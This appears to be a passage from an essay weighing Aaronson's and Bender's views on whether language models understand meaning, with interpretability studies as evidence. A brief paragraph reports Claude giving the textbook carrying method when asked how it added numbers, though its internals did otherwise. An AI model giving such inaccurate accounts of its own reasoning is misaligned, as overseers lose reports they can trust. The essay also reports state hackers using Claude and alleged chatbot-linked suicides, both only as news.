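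In a follow-up post, *AI safety: what should actually be done now?*, Aaronson acknowledged that Bender, Gebru and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had pointedly declined to sign. The skeptics who did sign included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, who had bet Aaronson that no AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026.

Davis comes closest to fitting the charge. In a February comment on Aaronson's blog, he wrote that "GPT is piffle" and called it a technological disease, comparable to Covid. But the comparison suggests how he could hold both views, since a virus has no intelligence and Covid killed millions of people.

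Marcus thinks neural networks don't understand the world, and he wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he is "really, deeply worried about AI". His worries include misinformation and systems that nobody controls very well. He was not especially concerned about extinction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*. So he too holds weaker versions of the first two beliefs, and these are compatible.

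It was just as hard to tell what other signatories believed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of an actual pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that a signature was poor evidence of what someone believed about GPT.

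Aaronson heard an even humbler motive from a friend who signed the letter. Researchers had been writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT when GPT-4 came out and made their work obsolete, and the friend didn't want this to happen again. Aaronson concluded that a six-month pause might not save civilization but was just long enough to get papers into conferences. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

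### Where Aaronson agrees with the ethics camp

Aaronson shared more of the ethics camp's concerns than one would guess from his jokes. When McCormack brought up scams and fake articles, Aaronson replied that telling bots from humans was the central problem he had worked on that year, and that a good solution could enormously reduce such abuse. His watermark was part of this work, though a scammer could switch to a model without one.

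In *Should GPT exist?*, he also proposed reserving "dangerous alignment failure" for when a model harms an actual person or helps someone with propaganda, cheating or fraud. GPT-3 could already help with all three. By his standard, then, a model can be dangerous without being an enormous advance.

Aaronson disagrees with the ethics camp about how loudly to complain about language models and what to do about them. He fears that if experts describe every rude or wrong answer as a dangerous failure, the public will learn to dismiss AI safety and won't listen when something serious happens. He dislikes bans because they take force to maintain, as the War on Drugs does, and because they can backfire. For example, he blames the campaign against nuclear power for decades of extra fossil fuel use.

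A commenter named Simon, who works in AI, thought Aaronson had misread the skeptics. He said the ones he knew had no contempt for users but distrusted companies that hype and sell biased software. They wanted people to use AI without making inequality worse, not to abandon it. Aaronson asked what, concretely, they wanted OpenAI to do differently, and offered to take any realistic ideas to his colleagues. The question was fair, and the demand for transparency in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) would have been a good place to start.

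Alexis Hunt, who had worked on limiting the misuse of Google's image recognition, compared language models to polluting factories. Polluters also say that nobody can point to a particular victim, but the small harms add up. Professors, for example, were already spending extra hours redesigning assignments and catching cheats. The comparison reminded Aaronson of religious conservatives who complain of "spiritual pollution", and he asked for statistics. A month later, Aaronson wrote that one major human tragedy might be enough to make him support a pause. Hunt told him that he focused too much on tragedies. She didn't expect AI to cause many of them, but said "I think it's going to cause a lot of statistics".

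Hunt had the stronger argument. Aaronson was right to ask for numbers, and someone could count a professor's lost hours just as chemists measure a factory's pollution. But anyone who waits for a tragedy will miss harm that is spread in small amounts across millions of people.

Aaronson's best argument against a pause is that the ethics camp's reasons for one would also have stopped the printing press, aviation and the internet. In *AI safety* he asks how anyone could study a technology's social effects before society starts using it. This is a strong objection to keeping models from the public until a committee approves them, but it has little force against rules on transparency or labour, which companies can follow while people use the product.

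### After the death toll of zero

On February 22, 2023, Aaronson wrote that, unless he was mistaken, ChatGPT had caused no deaths. He asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until its harms reached perhaps 0.001% of those we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. The next day a commenter pointed to drivers who had trusted Tesla's software so much that they fell asleep at the wheel. The commenter predicted that people looking for love would trust chatbots in the same way, leading to suicides.

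At the end of March, a reader posted a Belgian news report about a man who had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza (not ChatGPT). Another reader replied that depressed people have also killed themselves after reading certain books, so it is hard to say what caused a particular death. Aaronson nonetheless took the case seriously, writing in *AI safety* that the first such suicide had been one of his "fire alarms", events that ought to trigger a response agreed in advance. Cheating by students had been another, and both had now happened.

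Aaronson listed five more ways a chatbot could cause harm. It might help someone commit fraud by impersonating another person, help a hacker find weaknesses to exploit, or help a terrorist make weapons. A child might die because the parents followed its medical advice, or an intelligence service might use it to mass-produce propaganda. Finkelstein rewrote the list with "Internet" in place of "chatbot" and asked what should have been done about that. Aaronson's own argument about the printing press also counts against his warnings.

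Some later harms are only alleged. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself and helped him plan it. OpenAI denied responsibility. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Trump's artificial intelligence action plan is already stirring debate* that the spread of AI is pushing down wages and harming the environment, though she gives no figures there.

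The hacking alarm has also gone off. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. As Aaronson would expect, those attacks depended on how capable Claude had become, whereas the harm the Raines allege required only a program that could keep up a convincing conversation.

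## How do Bender and her allies answer arguments like his?

Emily Bender usually addresses arguments like Aaronson's in reply to interviewers, audiences or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, not to Aaronson by name. Her replies are still relevant to his argument because he and Altman both compare language models with people.

### A description, not an insult

In an October 2024 interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explains that she and her co-authors wanted the phrase to vividly convey that a language model handles the form of language and leaves out the meaning. People who identify strongly with AI heard it as an insult to the machines, and some began using it to insult other people. In Bender's view, saying that a model has no thoughts of its own just describes it, while saying the same of a person is dehumanizing. She would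 now point people to the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat something without understanding it, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

Aaronson could accept all of this, since he objected only to the inference that a language model can't do much because it has no thoughts of its own.

Bender sometimes makes that inference herself. During the interview, Eamon Costello read out remarks attributed to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In them, Schmidt told Stanford students to have a language model clone TikTok, take its users and music, and write the program in 30 seconds. Bender replied that this showed "a complete ignorance about how large language models work" and that you can't instruct a model to do that. She was right about the users, because a social network's value lies in the people on it. But models now write working apps from short instructions, and the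 distinction between form and meaning never ruled that out.

Costello also suggested that "parrot" is the wrong word for something that keeps producing new text. Bender answered that "stochastic" already covers this, since the model draws on probabilities and so parrots things back "but not verbatim". That answers the objection about copying, but it gives "parrot" a very broad meaning. If the repeated pieces can be as short as a token, any text counts as parroting, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

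### People and parrots

On December 4, 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender for *New York* magazine, Bender replied that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they measure the models against themselves and then devalue themselves to match what a model can do.

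In an interview with Bender, the philosopher Robert Farrow put the comparison more gently. He said a professor had joked to him about also thinking one word after another, and asked how we know that we aren't doing something similar. Bender, a linguist, replied that when people hear a language they know, they meet form and meaning together, so quickly that they can hardly tell the two apart. A language model's training data, she said, are literally sequences of letters.

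In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture from February, Bender (2026) uses a small example to show how much of the meaning lies outside the words. A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." Everyone agrees on what "yes" means, but A and B still have to work out what B was trying to convey. Bender says children learn language in exchanges like this, with people who are attending to the same things. A model can produce a plausible version of this conversation, so the example is better at illustrating what Bender means by "meaning" than at identifying a task that models will fail.

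Her argument does escape the objection that it proves too much. It runs roughly like this:

1. A system that learns only from linguistic form can't learn meaning.
2. Language models learn only from linguistic form.
3. Therefore language models don't learn meaning.

The second line of the argument is false of a child, who also sees, touches, wants things and has adults who respond to her, so the argument doesn't imply that people fail to understand. It also doesn't depend on any objection to mechanisms or prediction as such, so it could be sound even if brains turn out to predict the next word constantly. Aaronson's comparison with brains defeats the objection that "it's just a mechanism", but not this argument. However, Bender's conclusion applies only to systems for which the second line is true, and developers can change how they train their systems.

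Bender (2024) gives a blunter answer in the journal paper *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*. She reports that people now often ask her how they can know that she isn't just a stochastic parrot, and that she has decided not to have conversations with anyone who won't accept her humanity as a basic axiom. This is a reasonable rule about whom to talk to, but it doesn't answer the argument that Aaronson endorsed, because that argument starts from the fact that people think. Altman's joke is different because, taken literally, it does lower people to the level of the model.

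The same paper criticizes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had cited Helen Keller to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, and that language models might therefore be forming them too. Bender objects that he dehumanizes deafblind people by likening them to something clearly not human. She could also reply more simply that Keller could feel and smell, and that her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Keller's case shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but not that text alone is enough.

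### Is it still form alone?

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the first line of Bender's argument. He told Weil that treating meaning as a link between words and things is a "narrow position". He prefers a broader view, in which a word's meaning can be "a description of the contexts in which it appears". In his 2022 essay *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, he gives the example of a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Somebody who has held one and heard it played has a richer idea of what the word means than somebody who only knows that it's a bit like an oboe, but it would be odd to say the second person has no idea.

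Most of what people know about Napoleon or electrons comes from words, so Manning is right that text can carry much meaning. Bender's best reply is that a person who learns about the shehnai has already heard an oboe, or at least a whistle. A model trained only on text can relate words only to other words. Manning's account of meaning is also rather loose. When Weil asked him to define the term, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." When the two linguists debated at a conference in July 2022, Bender said that children learn language through relationships with caregivers, while Manning said their learning is "self-supervised" like a language model's.

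The dispute is partly about how to define meaning. If a model has learned how words pattern together, it almost automatically has some meaning under Manning's definition and none under Bender's. Choosing between these definitions doesn't help predict whether the model can debug a program.

The second argument has held up less well than the first. Many leading models now train on pictures as well as text, and Bender and Koller had already accepted that text paired with photographs might teach some meaning. In the interview, Bender didn't deny that a model could contain some mapping between text and image, but she warned that people will overestimate it because they do so much of the sense-making themselves. That's a good warning, but it doesn't show that the mapping is absent. A photograph of a coconut links the word to something outside language, though it doesn't show what a particular speaker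 wants done with the coconut.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks further challenges the premise that language models are trained only on form. A model writes many attempts at a program, a computer runs each one against tests, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Whether a program passes depends on what it does when it runs, so the tests supply the partial link to meaning that Bender and Koller had already granted. The tests provide little information, often one pass or fail for thousands of tokens, and only where a computer can check the result. So a model may have a real connection to what code does but no such connection to grief or the taste of coconut.

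Developers also train models on human feedback, adjusting them to give answers that people rate more highly. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who respects the parrot paper, struggles to reconcile this training with the paper's central passage, which he reads sentence by sentence. He finds it hardest to accept that generated text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry calibrates these systems to an imagined reader.

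Salvaggio defends the passage's other two denials, about intent and a model of the world, with some adjustment. He says the text carries the intentions of the company that built the model and the user who wrote the prompt, not the model's own. The model may have a model of "its own world", a closed system of language that differs from the state of ours. He thinks giving it a live railway timetable makes it more useful without changing this, since the train still reaches it as text. (A passenger at home also knows the train only through text, but she can go to the station and look.) "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and Salvaggio notices that much of the web is people doing just that. He answers that only the form of their sharing survives in the data, and adds that a dog can go to church "but it cannot be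 Catholic".

In Salvaggio's version, a stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text without accountability or informed intention. Aaronson would have little reason to dispute this definition, because it makes no prediction about what the system can do.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, narrowed the phrase in another way in a 2026 blog post. She distinguishes language models from the AI systems that people build from them, and says the systems are not stochastic parrots. Such a system might combine a language model with a search engine, a calculator and a program that feeds the results back into the model. This concedes a lot, because people who call ChatGPT a parrot nearly always mean the whole product. The distinction also tempts people to credit every success to the other parts, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean only checked.

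Bender (2026) also argues, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "AI" lumps together chess programs, protein-folding software, machine translation and language models. These are separate, purpose-built systems, she says, and grouping them creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She's right that a protein model's success isn't evidence of what a chatbot can do. But the model that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture was, according to OpenAI, a general-purpose one.

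The phrase "stochastic parrots" now covers so many claims that it is hard to refute or defend. One critique from 2026 lists seven, including that a model only tracks which tokens follow which, that its reasoning will collapse on unfamiliar problems, that it can't update what it knows, that nobody can hold it to account, and that it lacks something like a soul. According to the critique, somebody who loses the argument on one of these can move to another without admitting it. That's a fair objection, and similar to Aaronson's complaint about goalposts. But the list doesn't separately include the claim Bender cares about most, that a model's words don't connect to anything outside language.

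### What researchers found inside models

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what it has learned. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) is the classic early case. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each transcript was a list of squares such as "E3", and the model got neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. On those unfamiliar games, the new version's top prediction was illegal about 0.02% of the time.

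Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong for only 1.7% of squares. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers altered the internal activity to flip a disc on the model's "board". The predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Compared with the legal moves on that board, the model's predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position before the change and about 0.1 after it.

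The Othello result counts strongly against the idea that a next-token predictor can only stitch old sequences together. It's also a counterexample to the claim that training on form can never produce a model of the world behind the text, at least when that world is tiny. But English doesn't determine the world as completely as an Othello transcript determines the board. The model also doesn't intend to win or to communicate anything.

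In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which features influenced which. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". In another test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them made the line end in "habit" instead.

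"Haphazardly" is the wrong word for a process that picks a rhyme and then writes a line to reach it. Whether the Texas features also refute "without any reference to meaning" depends on how one settles the earlier dispute about meaning. The features connect "Dallas" with "Austin" in a way that works like knowledge, which is enough for Manning. Bender can reply that they connect words with other words, and that the experiment did not test for a connection between the features and the actual place.

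One of Anthropic's results even helps Bender's case. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, which is closer to parroting than to reporting what it had done. The researchers' own method is also limited, since it gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

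### "Just by chance"

Bender made her boldest claim about performance in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024. Her slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), state that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". The student newspaper, The Student Life, reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* that she added that you might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random.

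Taken literally, this is false. A person answering twenty yes-or-no questions by coin toss would get them all right about once in a million tries, and shaking a toy would not produce correct answers to five Olympiad problems.

In the 2024 interview, she said that a model is always working with "what's a likely next word", and that if this corresponds to something true, it does so by chance. She probably means that nothing in the process selects for truth, even though the output isn't random. Likely words would then be true only by coincidence, as when a stopped clock shows the right time.

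But when a model's likely answer is also true, there is usually a reason. "Paris" is the likely next word after "The capital of France is" because millions of people who knew the answer wrote it down. Where writers were mistaken, or never wrote about a question, the likely answer may be false, and a model may invent a court case in the same tone it uses for facts. That is a serious weakness of learning from text, but it means the model's accuracy depends on its sources, not on luck, just as a thermometer can be reliably accurate without aiming at truth. When developers reward correct answers, even the careful version of Bender's claim fails, because the training selects for correctness.

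Bender was talking about chatbots as a replacement for search engines, where a user gets one answer and often has no easy way to check it. Her advice doesn't depend on the claim about chance, because it also applies to chatbots that are much more reliable than a Magic 8 Ball. She argued that a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, presumably because people stop checking. She said that even one that was always right would be bad for finding information, because users would no longer refine their questions or compare sources.

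Bender also doubts that high test scores show that a model understands language. She gives the example of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that scored above the human baseline on a set of language tasks in 2021. A news site reported that it had outperformed humans at understanding language, but nobody had shown that it used the same abilities as people to do the tasks. In a March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, she said that text-in, text-out tests only measure how closely a system models its training data, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, but thought people could judge it by probing a system in conversation.

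Her objection is very strong for DeBERTa, because the tasks were proxies for something else that people wanted to measure. It is much weaker when people want the task itself done. A mathematician who needs a proof has one once the proof is verified, whatever abilities went into writing it. If nobody had solved the problem before, the training data can't have contained the answer.

Bender accepts this sort of test elsewhere. She told her interviewers that machine translation is a reasonably well-defined technology, so people can test it for the languages and kinds of document they care about. She contrasted it with what Timnit Gebru calls "everything machines", which nobody can evaluate because nobody can test everything. By that standard, people can test how well language models write proofs, and the models have passed some extremely hard tests. But a patient can't judge from a model's good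 record at proofs whether to trust it about her medicine.
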